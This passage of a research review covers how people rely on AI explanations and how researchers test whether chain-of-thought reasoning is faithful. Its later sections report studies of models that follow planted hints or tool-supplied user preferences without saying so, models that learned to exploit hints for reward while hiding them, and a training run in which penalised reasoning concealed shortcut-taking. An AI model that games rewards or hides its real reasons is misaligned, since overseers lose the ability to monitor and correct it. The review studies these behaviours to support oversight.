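If the chain of thought helped beyond improving the advice, it most likely did so by making radiologists accept correct advice more often. They followed correct diagnoses 91% to 94% of the time with the chain of thought, compared with 81% to 90% with the standard answer. It might also have helped radiologists who rejected a wrong diagnosis find the right one, but the rate at which they followed the AI doesn't measure that. The experiment also didn't ask radiologists for a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so those counted as following it include some who would have given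 the same diagnosis anyway.

The radiologists found the three formats about equally helpful, even though the differential diagnosis led them to repeat the AI's mistakes more than twice as often as the other two. A hospital that chose a format by asking its doctors would have had no reason to avoid the differential diagnosis.

### Reasoning with planted flaws

Neither medical experiment asked people whether the reasoning itself was sound. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, did. They used 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, and an AI verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. GPT-4V wrote a chain of thought for each, which the researchers checked and then either left intact or damaged in one of three ways:

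- an *omission* removed an important step or premise
- a *contradiction* made one part conflict with another
- a *hallucination* added a detail that was not in the picture or the text

In one study, 800 online workers each read a single chain of thought. They said whether it contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system on seven-point scales.

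| Reasoning | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About two-thirds of readers noticed contradictions and hallucinations, but most missed omissions. Some who reported an omission may have been guessing, since 15.5% of readers reported an error even when the reasoning was sound. Readers can find a contradiction or an invented detail in the text itself, but to notice an omission they have to know what a complete argument would contain. Park and colleagues add that some readers may have thought the missing step too obvious to need stating.

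Readers who missed a flaw gave ratings close to those for sound reasoning, averaging 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, while readers who noticed one averaged 3.30 and 1.99. In 27.5% of the cases with an omission, readers both missed it and gave a high rating for agreement or trust, about twice the share for the other two flaws.

Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and both were lower among people who reported an error (correlations of −0.29 and −0.45). Park and colleagues suggest that people trust reasoning largely because they like its conclusion, and look less hard for flaws when they agree with the verdict. They acknowledge that the experiment cannot establish that order of events. Finding a flaw could equally have made people doubt the verdict. All the workers also answered the question about errors first, and those who reported an error may then have felt obliged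 to give a low trust rating.

The evidence on tone is stronger in this respect because the researchers assigned tone at random. They rewrote the reasoning with cautious words such as "perhaps" or confident ones such as "definitely", or left the wording neutral. Across the flawed and sound versions together, confident wording significantly reduced reports of errors. Of the readers, 50.4% reported an error when the wording was cautious, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. The drop was largest for reasoning with an omission. Readers' agreement and trust hardly changed. Confident wording may have made them less able to see flaws, or only less willing to report them.

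The participants were laypeople giving quick opinions on moral questions, which have no answer they could look up. Park and colleagues chose these questions as a difficult case and expected people to be less easily swayed in a subject like mathematics. They measured ratings rather than decisions, so the study shows what people overlook in an explanation but not how often they act on bad advice as a result.

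Using a second AI to check the reasoning helps only partly. Park and colleagues gave the same task to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models caught 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. The wording of the request mattered a great deal. In one comparison, the checker caught 31% of omissions when asked a generic question and 79% when the question described the possible kinds of flaw, with no more false alarms. When asked specifically about omissions, it caught 90% but also reported errors in half of the sound examples.

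### What expertise adds

The three experiments fit the idea that readers seldom work through an AI's reasoning step by step, and judge it mainly by whether it reads well and whether they accept its conclusion. On this account, experts can often form their own view of the conclusion, so they notice a wrong one however well the AI argues for it. Laypeople often have no view of their own, and the AI's explanation helps them form one.

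Xu told Columbia DBMI that an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for someone with less experience "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence that convinces them". The layperson's judgement can then become circular, with the diagnosis and its rationale each making the other seem right.

The radiologists' behaviour supports this account, because they too paid more attention to the diagnosis than to the reasoning. When GPT-4's diagnosis was right, they followed its chain of thought 90.8% of the time if the explanation was correct and 94.0% of the time if it was not. They did well because they could judge the diagnosis, and there is little sign that they checked the steps. Spitzer and colleagues similarly conclude from these figures that an error in the diagnosis affects doctors more than an error in the explanation.

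Expertise should help most in noticing what an explanation leaves out. In the skin study, researchers told GPT-4V to list only the criteria it was certain of and to skip any without visible evidence. A rationale for melanoma would therefore mention the irregular border but not the features that pointed to a harmless mole. A dermatologist knows which features to look for and may notice that the list is one-sided. Most laypeople would have to rely on the list, and the results of Park and colleagues suggest that they would not notice the omissions.

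None of the experiments tests this account directly. Laypeople and physicians in the skin study did different tasks, and the students differed from the physicians in age and motivation as well as in knowledge. Expertise also does not always protect people from being misled, since matching examples misled the bird experts. A well-chosen example or argument may be most persuasive to someone who knows enough to follow it but not to refute it.

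Even specialists differ in how they respond to explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's advice alone, then with advice plus an explanation designed to resemble a dermatologist's own. Their average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanations, but 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. The same people took part in both phases, so practice may have contributed to the gain. Some of the individual changes would have happened by chance.

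The two medical experiments' results for doctors differ less than they seem to. Rationales had no measurable effect on the physicians, while the chain of thought helped the radiologists. But the plausible range for the rationale's effect, compared with the bare diagnosis, was −20.7 to 4.4 points, and the range for the chain of thought's effect, compared with the standard answer, was 0.3 to 14.2 points. A benefit of one to four points would be consistent with both, and close to the small average gain from older kinds of explanation.

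The difference in effects might also be real. In the radiology experiment, GPT-4 produced the diagnosis and the reasoning together, and asking for the reasoning improved the diagnosis. In the skin experiment, GPT-4V could only defend a label that the classifier had already chosen, so its text could not improve the advice. The radiologists were also specialists reading about findings in their own field. When a chain of thought cites "numerous hepatic masses", a radiologist knows what that means and can confirm it in the patient's description in seconds. The primary care physicians had to decide whether a blurred edge in a photograph was what GPT-4V said it was, in diseases that they seldom diagnosed correctly.

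### When the AI is better than the doctor

Both medical experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation, and the skin study collected its data in 2024. By late 2026 the best diagnostic systems were much stronger. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results of a study in *Science* of a system called MAI-DxO. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) describes the system as simulating a panel of clinical experts. MAI-DxO and a group of generalist doctors worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for doctors with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

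The doctors worked alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases as hard as those in the first set. The study compared the AI with doctors but did not test what doctors do with its explanations. Still, accepting more advice from a system this accurate will tend to improve doctors' diagnoses.

When an AI is this accurate, a doctor's expertise also becomes a weaker check on it. If the doctor and the AI make unrelated errors, and their accuracies match those from the hard cases, the AI will be the correct one about 90% of the time when exactly one of them is right. On the emergency cases, the figure is about 82%. A doctor who rejects an explanation because its conclusion looks wrong will then usually be rejecting a correct diagnosis. The physicians in the skin study may already have been in this position, since they were far less accurate than the AI even after reading its advice.

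A doctor in that position can no longer judge an answer by their own first impression. They need evidence they can check, such as a finding on the scan or a blood result that rules out the alternative. A chain of thought may contain such evidence, but it may also contain a fluent argument with a missing step. In either case, it may not reflect the model's real reasons.

The AI's advantage varies greatly by task, which makes general rules about when to defer to it risky. LaGrego (2026), in *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, reports on a study in which a modern AI model did better than less experienced clinicians but worse than expert dermatologists. Lynch (2026), in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, tested two of the most capable language models of the time, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on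 200 skin lesions. Each chose the right diagnosis from six possibilities for 42% of the lesions, while an image classifier based on a 2015 design was right for about 62%. The lesions were harder than average to diagnose, because a doctor had been worried enough to biopsy every one.

One of them was an early melanoma on a patient's ear. Both language models called it a harmless growth and said the patient could be discharged. An expert might have recognised the melanoma and ignored the advice, but a layperson who had photographed their own ear would have had much less knowledge with which to judge it. In the skin study, a written rationale made laypeople more likely to accept a wrong answer.

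## How effort, timing and interface design change the effect of explanations

People may not use an explanation even when it contains what they need to check an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check AI advice by weighing the effort against what they stand to gain, often without being aware of it. If so, an explanation that fails in one setting may work in another where checking is easier or mistakes have worse consequences.

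The researchers state this account in words, but a simplified version fits on one line. Let *p* be how likely the person thinks the AI is to be wrong, *B* the benefit of replacing a wrong answer with a right one, and *C* the cost of checking in time and effort. If checking always reveals the right answer, people should check when:

*p* × *B* > *C*

If an AI is wrong 20% of the time and a right answer earns 50 cents, checking its answers is worth 10 cents each on average. If a right answer earns 1 cent, checking is worth a fifth of a cent, and few people would bother.

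An explanation can lower *C*, as a route drawn through a maze does. But it changes what people do only if the expected gain justifies the effort of using the explanation and does not justify the effort of doing the task unaided. On a very easy task, people would check without the explanation. If using the explanation takes as much work as the task, it gives them no new reason to check.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think many earlier experiments fell into one of these two groups. They suggest that in Bansal and colleagues' experiment, the beer reviews were too easy to need an explanation, and the explanations for the LSAT questions were too complicated to save people any work.

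### Five experiments with mazes

To test the account, the researchers asked 731 people to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people were in pilot studies. Its route crossed a wall whenever it was wrong.

| What varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance in large mazes, but not measurably in small or medium ones |
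| Highlighted route or written directions ("left, up, right") | 340 | Overreliance was lower with the highlighted route in medium and large mazes |
| How obvious the AI's error was | 286 | Overreliance was lowest when the route changed colour after crossing a wall |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the larger bonus |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for a highlighted route than for written directions |

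Some people's results count in more than one row, because the second and third studies reused data from earlier ones.

In large mazes, the researchers estimated the effect of the highlighted route at 1.74 (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), apparently in log-odds. That would mean the odds of accepting wrong advice were nearly six times as high without the route. The route also made people more accurate overall in these mazes. Because the AI was usually right, rejecting its advice indiscriminately would probably have made them less accurate, so the route seems to have helped them tell right advice from wrong.

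The results did not confirm the researchers' prediction that the route would reduce overreliance in medium mazes too. The estimate was smaller, and its interval included zero (0.92, from −0.31 to 2.08). The most striking result, that nobody accepted wrong advice when the route turned blue after crossing a wall, comes from only 15 people. A real program that could mark where its own route broke the rules could also discard the route, so users would rarely see such an error.

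The mazes were close to a best case for explanations because every wrong answer came with a flaw anyone could spot, and some participants enjoyed the task as a game. The results show that effort matters when checking is possible, but they do not show how much it matters when an explanation is vague or the outcome is uncertain.

### Whether explanations trigger acceptance

A rival view is that people treat the presence of any explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, and accept more of its advice whatever the explanation contains. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which explanations with no useful content raised trust in a recommendation system nearly as much as real ones did.

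The written directions help separate the two views. If any explanation triggers acceptance, people who saw directions should have accepted more wrong advice than people who saw only the AI's answer. An exploratory analysis found no difference in mazes of any size. The highlighted routes, which contained the same information in an easier-to-use form, reduced overreliance. The effect of the bonus is less decisive. People relied less on wrong advice when they were paid more to be right, but people who take explanations as a sign of competence might do the same.

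However, easier checking cannot explain every result. Laypeople judging moles accepted more wrong advice when it came with a rationale than when they saw the diagnosis alone. The inequality can account for this if a fluent rationale lowers *p*, the person's estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong. An explanation would then make checking easier but also make it seem less necessary. The first effect could dominate in a maze, where the error is plain to anyone who looks, and the second could dominate when a layperson cannot assess the mole.

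This combination of the two views is plausible, but it could fit almost any result after the fact. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how likely people think the AI is to be wrong and how much effort checking takes, then use those measurements to predict when people will accept its advice.

### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see the advice, or make them pause before they act on it. In medicine, *cognitive forcing functions* are measures such as checklists and time-outs that interrupt a quick judgement. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos adapted the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), which reports an experiment with 199 people.

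Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI found the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately, sometimes with a note when the AI was uncertain. In three other designs, people had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the advice.

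| | No AI | Explained advice shown immediately | Explained advice with forced thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced thinking helped people resist wrong advice, but on meals where the AI gave wrong advice, they still did much worse than people without an AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, so people must have done worse when the AI was right. Judging from the figures, they found the right ingredient in those cases about 67% of the time with forced thinking and 72% without it. People could produce this pattern simply by following the AI less often, so the experiment is weak evidence that they became better at judging advice.

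The three designs did not differ significantly from one another. People rated them as more complex than the designs that showed advice immediately. Across all the designs with AI advice, people tended to do worst on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system most.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forced thinking mainly helped people who enjoy mental effort, but the evidence is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the rate of finding the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29% among people who enjoy mental effort and from 9% to 26% among those who enjoy it less. A clear difference between the groups appeared only on the harder measure, which also required finding the best replacement.

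A newer experiment found that answering before seeing the AI's prediction can backfire. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using their grades, family background and fee payments. Half saw the AI's prediction immediately, and half made their own prediction first. Some people in each half also saw the three facts that best supported the AI's prediction. The simulated AI correctly predicted the outcomes of 11 of the 15 students.

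People who answered before seeing the AI's advice accepted more wrong advice, with or without explanations. Their odds of accepting it were about 1.6 times those of people who saw the advice immediately. Their overall agreement with the AI rose less, and the increase was not quite statistically significant, so there is no sign that they became more discerning. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes compared with 13.8. The finding about wrong advice is based on only four students about whom the AI was wrong, and a different set might have given a different result.

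Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a student were more open to the AI's view. They cite an earlier study in which veterinary radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, so the effect of answering first seems to depend on the task. In the skin study, seeing the advice first or second made no significant difference to accuracy.

The two tasks also differ in how much careful thought can reveal. In the meal experiment, the AI erred by overlooking an ingredient that people could see in the photograph. In the graduation task, nothing in a student's record can prove that the student will graduate, so people who think harder may be no surer of their own answer and no better able to resist the AI's. This would explain why the results differ, but nobody has tested it by varying the task within one experiment.

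### Adapting explanations to a person's trust

Forcing everyone to think hard about every case wastes effort on cases where they were already judging the advice well. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) instead changed what people saw based on their current trust in the AI. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

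These ratings predicted whether people followed the AI's advice. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The researchers tested two kinds of explanation, both written by the language model GPT-4o. When trust was below 5, some people saw a *supporting explanation*, which gave reasons for the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, others saw a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The main outcome, total inappropriate reliance, was measured in cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. It was the rate of rejecting right advice plus the rate of accepting wrong advice.

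Supporting explanations shown when trust was low reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and on whether the AI was overconfident. Counter-explanations shown when trust was high reduced it by 19% to 36%. Showing either kind every time was less useful, and constant supporting explanations made doctors' diagnoses less accurate.

Subtracting this total from 100% gives the gap between how often people accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice, so a lower total means they are better at telling the two apart.

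Srinivasan and Thomason also tested the approach on science questions, using a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, and 30 people per group. The results below come from moments of low or high trust.

| | Same advice throughout | Advice adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right advice rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
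| Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |

The gap between accepting right and wrong advice grew from 16.5 to 31.8 percentage points. This is some of the better evidence that explanations can help people tell right advice from wrong, but it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the explanations themselves. In the simulated tests, people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and in another test, a 10-second pause at moments of high trust reduced inappropriate reliance without any explanation. With Llama, people saw a counter-explanation only if at least one of the model's ten attempts at the question had reached the other answer, so seeing one already indicated that the model's answer was less certain.

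The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was already low or high. Earlier explanations may have changed who reached those moments, so the groups compared may not have been alike even though the researchers assigned people at random.

The method would be hard to apply in ordinary use because people rarely learn the right answer after every decision, and few would want to rate their trust each time. The researchers tried to estimate trust from the AI's record and people's answers, but the estimates were only moderately correlated with the ratings (at most 0.51 on new data). Adapting to trust could also do harm if the trust is deserved. When an AI is far more accurate than its user, a counter-explanation may persuade the user to reject good advice.

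### Linking answers to evidence

Other interfaces are designed to make answers easier to check by showing what supports them. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one for researchers who use a language model to ask questions about scientific papers. It splits both the answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them, so readers can see which of the answer's claims the papers support and which relevant claims the answer leaves out.

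In the test, 26 research staff at NASA edited two drafts about missions to Mars that a language model had written. Each person used PaperTrail for one draft and ordinary links to source passages for the other. People trusted the language model less with PaperTrail, rating their trust at an average of 3.68 out of 7, compared with 4.22 with ordinary links. Yet they changed the drafts about as much in both conditions. On a scale where 1 means an unchanged draft, the averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with ordinary links.

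PaperTrail may have raised people's estimate of how likely the AI was to be wrong without making checking easy enough. PaperTrail took about 90 seconds to answer a new question, and the researchers had asked people to aim for 20 minutes per task. Participants also found it less usable than the ordinary links. One participant said the time limit made them depend on the AI more and check less.

The study measured how much text people changed, not whether the changes were improvements, so it can't show whether they became better at telling right claims from wrong ones. Deleting a true sentence would have counted as less reliance, just as deleting a false one would. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a modest change in editing.

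Breaking advice into parts can make people less critical of it. In the used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people who saw separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications accepted right advice 74.7% of the time, compared with 69.8% for those who saw only the combined advice. But they also accepted wrong advice more often (64.2% compared with 58.1%). The gap between acceptance of right and wrong advice shrank slightly, from 11.7 to 10.5 percentage points, so the separate assessments made people more likely to accept advice but no better at telling right advice from wrong.

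The increase came from cars on which the two assessments agreed. For those cars, people overrode wrong advice 25.0% of the time when they could see the agreement and 37.5% of the time when they could not. Both assessments came from the same language model, so their agreement was not independent confirmation. The paper proposes showing separate assessments only when they conflict and telling people what a conflict means for the AI's reliability. This would help only if the AI is wrong more often when its assessments conflict, which was not true of the cars in this experiment.

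Kim and colleagues found, according to a summary by Martin-Boyle and colleagues, that explanations from language models tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers. By contrast, sources that people could check reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported appropriate reliance on right ones. The sources thus helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, which fits the idea that people need something they can verify.

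*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites a related finding that inconsistencies within an explanation reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. Inconsistencies are easy to find because readers need only the text in front of them. However, checking for them would not help readers detect a wrong answer with a consistent explanation.

### Telling people when the AI fails

All these interfaces require people to examine each piece of advice, which they may not have time to do. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study of clinicians who had no time to study feature-based explanations for individual patients and asked instead for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Learning about the AI as a whole takes effort only once, and people can then use what they learned in every case.

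Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong tested *behaviour descriptions*, which tell people how well an AI does on particular kinds of case without saying why it gave any one answer. In experiments on fake reviews, satellite images and birds, they found that these descriptions could improve decisions by helping people spot the AI's failures and by making people rely on the AI more where it was more accurate than they were. Both effects direct reliance to the cases where it is warranted, though only the first requires people to catch individual errors.

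A description can also show people where checking is worth the effort. Suppose a bird classifier mislabels 10% of photographs overall, but 55% of those taken in poor light and 5% of the rest. If 10 of every 100 photographs were taken in poor light, a birdwatcher who checks only those 10 can expect to find more than half of the errors. Someone who knew only the overall error rate would have to check more than 50 randomly chosen photographs to expect to find as many.

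The birdwatcher doesn't need to know how the classifier works, but someone must first find the pattern in its errors. An update to the classifier could change that pattern and make the description outdated. The description may also make people less careful with photographs taken in good light, where nearly half of the errors in this example occur.

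## How to test whether an explanation gives the real reasons

People can decide better with an explanation that does not give the AI's real reasons, and no better with one that does. Researchers therefore need separate tests for three questions:

- Is the explanation faithful?
- Does a person learn the AI's reasons from it?
- Does the person make better decisions with it?

Cases from earlier research show that an explanation can pass one of these tests and fail another.

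| Explanation | Faithful? | Person learns the reasons? | Person decides better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete list of a large model's numerical weights | Yes | No | No |
| The visible formula in the apartment experiments | Yes | Yes | No |
| A valid route through a maze, drawn by a separate program | No | No | Yes |

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a model's weights as an example of an explanation that is perfectly faithful, because it reproduces every answer the model gives, but hard for people to interpret. The apartment formula was easy to follow, yet people who saw it corrected the model's large mistakes less. A route through the maze proves that the maze has a solution, even if the AI only guessed that it had one.

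Researchers can test faithfulness without human participants because it concerns only the AI and its explanation. Answering the other two questions requires participants, and the last question is about what Guo and colleagues call the behavioural value of an explanation.

### Changing what the explanation calls decisive

Suppose an AI labels a photograph "song sparrow," and an explanation attributes the label to the streaks on the bird's breast. In an *intervention test*, researchers edit out the streaks and run the AI again. If the label stays the same without the streaks but changes when they edit out the branch the bird is sitting on, the explanation probably gave the wrong reason.

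An unchanged answer doesn't prove the explanation wrong, because the AI may have relied on two features, such as the streaks and the shape of the bill, either of which was enough. Researchers can check for this by removing both. A changed answer can mislead too, because the edit may leave a smear unlike anything in the training data, and the AI may be reacting to that. Researchers can compare the result with an edit of the same size to a part of the picture that is irrelevant according to the explanation.

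Sia and colleagues designed an intervention test for written explanations. Their model compared statements with pictures, and the test rewrites the statement using the logic of the explanation. Suppose the picture shows a sleeping cat, the statement is "The dog is asleep", and the model answers "contradicts" because a cat is not a dog. The test changes the statement to "The cat is asleep", and if the explanation gave the model's reason, the model should now answer "follows". Nobody has to predict an answer from the explanation, so label leakage cannot inflate the score.

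The test assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason. If the cat in the picture were awake, the rewritten statement would still be false, and the test would wrongly mark the explanation as unfaithful. Rewriting is also error-prone. Given the statement "the boy is outside" and an explanation that tyre swings are usually outside, simple substitution produces a statement that the boy is a tyre swing. Sia and colleagues used language models for the rewriting, and the results were closer to what people wrote than those produced by fixed rules.

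Researchers can also edit a model's chain of thought and see whether its answer changes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same without the second half of the reasoning, the model did not need that half to reach it. The answers depended on the written reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

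An intervention test can confirm that a stated reason mattered, but not that the explanation includes all the important ones. To find omissions, researchers need to know about at least one influence in advance.

### Planting a cue

In a *planted-cue test*, researchers add something that may sway the AI's answer, then check whether the explanation reports it. Young ran such a test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

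1. The model answers a question.
2. It answers the same question with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong answer.
3. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint counts as having influenced it.
4. Another language model reads the chain of thought and judges whether it acknowledges the hint.

Five kinds of written hint influenced 10,276 answers. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young scored the same answers by a second method and got quite different results.

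| What the hint said | Acknowledged, main judge | Acknowledged, second method |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| An automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method automatically passed any chain of thought that contained certain phrases, such as a mention of what the professor believed, and sent only the rest to a panel of three language models. The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A chain of thought that mentions the professor but then argues for the answer on other grounds could pass under one method and fail under the other. Researchers therefore need to decide whether an explanation must admit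 to acting on a hint or only mention it.

Rates from different studies are hard to compare for similar reasons. According to Young, Anthropic researchers found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged influential hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader standard for acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The Anthropic researchers also found that models that had learned during training to exploit hints for reward mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

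Some of the switched answers in Young's test were probably due to chance. A model that is unsure may change its answer whenever the wording of a question changes, and it then has no influence to report. When Young moved the target answer to the top of the list without adding any text, 186 answers switched to it. If the same number of the 650 switches to the model's supposed earlier answer were due to chance, the acknowledgement rate for the remaining 464 could be as high as 50%, compared with the reported 35.5%.

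People who receive AI advice often see only a short rationale, which may omit more than the full chain of thought does. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, the reader would not learn about the hint from the final answer.

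### Cues that arrive indirectly

An AI assistant may also pick up a cue from a user's emails or notes. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues…*, tested 15 models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The models also received information about the user's preferences, such as whether they were liberal or conservative, either in the user's message or in the output of a tool such as an email search. The information either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from raw material.

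Gema and colleagues measured how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the preference. They then calculated how often answers followed the preference with no such record:

Unrecorded following = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those answers whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records this in 60% of those cases, then 20% of all answers (0.5 × 0.4) follow the preference with no record of it in the reasoning.

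All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool than when it came in the user's message, with gaps of 8 to 77 percentage points. Telling models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven points. The models also recorded the decision less often when they had to infer the preference. Because an answer can agree with a preference by coincidence, the researchers counted only questions on which the model took no firm position without the cue. This makes coincidence less likely but does not show that the preference caused each answer.

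Another result is more reassuring. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) found that models not told to hide their reasoning followed complex hints without mentioning them at most 30% of the time, for every combination of model and hint type.

### When training penalises the reasoning

Training can make an explanation less faithful while making it look better. Developers penalise models for taking shortcuts, which earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google accidentally applied such a penalty to the model's written reasoning in one training run.

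Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common during the run, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving when it was getting worse. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, discussion of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run with the penalty was small and not part of any released model.

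Readers are unlikely to notice omissions like these. Park and colleagues planted omissions in moral reasoning, and their participants missed most of them. The researchers also examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that omissions were the most common type of flaw.

A planted-cue test also checks only whether the model reports the planted cue, so a model that reports the professor's opinion may still leave out other influences. The test may also become less informative as models improve. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that more capable models will stop being misled by such hints, leaving researchers with few influenced answers to examine.

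### Predicting answers to altered inputs

Researchers can test whether an explanation teaches someone the AI's reasons by changing the question and asking that person to predict the AI's new answer. The explanation reveals the original answer, but not necessarily the new one. Researchers call success on this test *counterfactual simulatability*.

Chen and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 said it was hard to get a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually accurate, yet it would lead readers to predict the wrong answer about pork belly.

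In their experiments, a language model wrote related questions for each explanation. Crowd workers used the explanation to infer the AI's answer to each question, and the researchers compared these inferences with the AI's actual answers. They left out questions for which the explanation implied no answer. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the inferences matched the AI's answers about 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. Inferences from chains of thought were not much more accurate than those from explanations written after the answer.

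To check the method, Chen and colleagues made a model argue for the answer it had rejected. Inferences from these explanations were right 38.2% of the time, compared with 83.4% for normal explanations, so the test can detect an explanation that does not match the model's own answer. People's ratings of how convincing an explanation was did not correlate with how well it predicted the AI's answers. Training models to write explanations that people like may therefore not make the explanations more informative.

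The 80% figure does not show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made predictions without them. People might have scored well by assuming that the AI would answer correctly. Crowd workers had to pass a qualifying test and then apply the explanation wherever it was relevant. The experiment therefore measured what the explanations implied to careful readers, and ordinary users may learn less from them.

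Mayne and colleagues added the missing comparison. They took 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets, such as two heart patients who differed in age. Five language models acted as observers. Each saw the AI's answer to the first case and predicted its answer to the second, once with the AI's explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

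Normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across the 18 models tested, explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, or about 4 to 11 percentage points of accuracy.

An explanation might raise an observer's accuracy just by helping them think about the case. To check this, Mayne and colleagues also gave observers explanations written by other models that had reached the same answer. A model's own explanations were more useful, even when the other models were stronger. This is some of the better evidence that language models' explanations contain real information about how the models reach their answers.

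About 5% to 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle against taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

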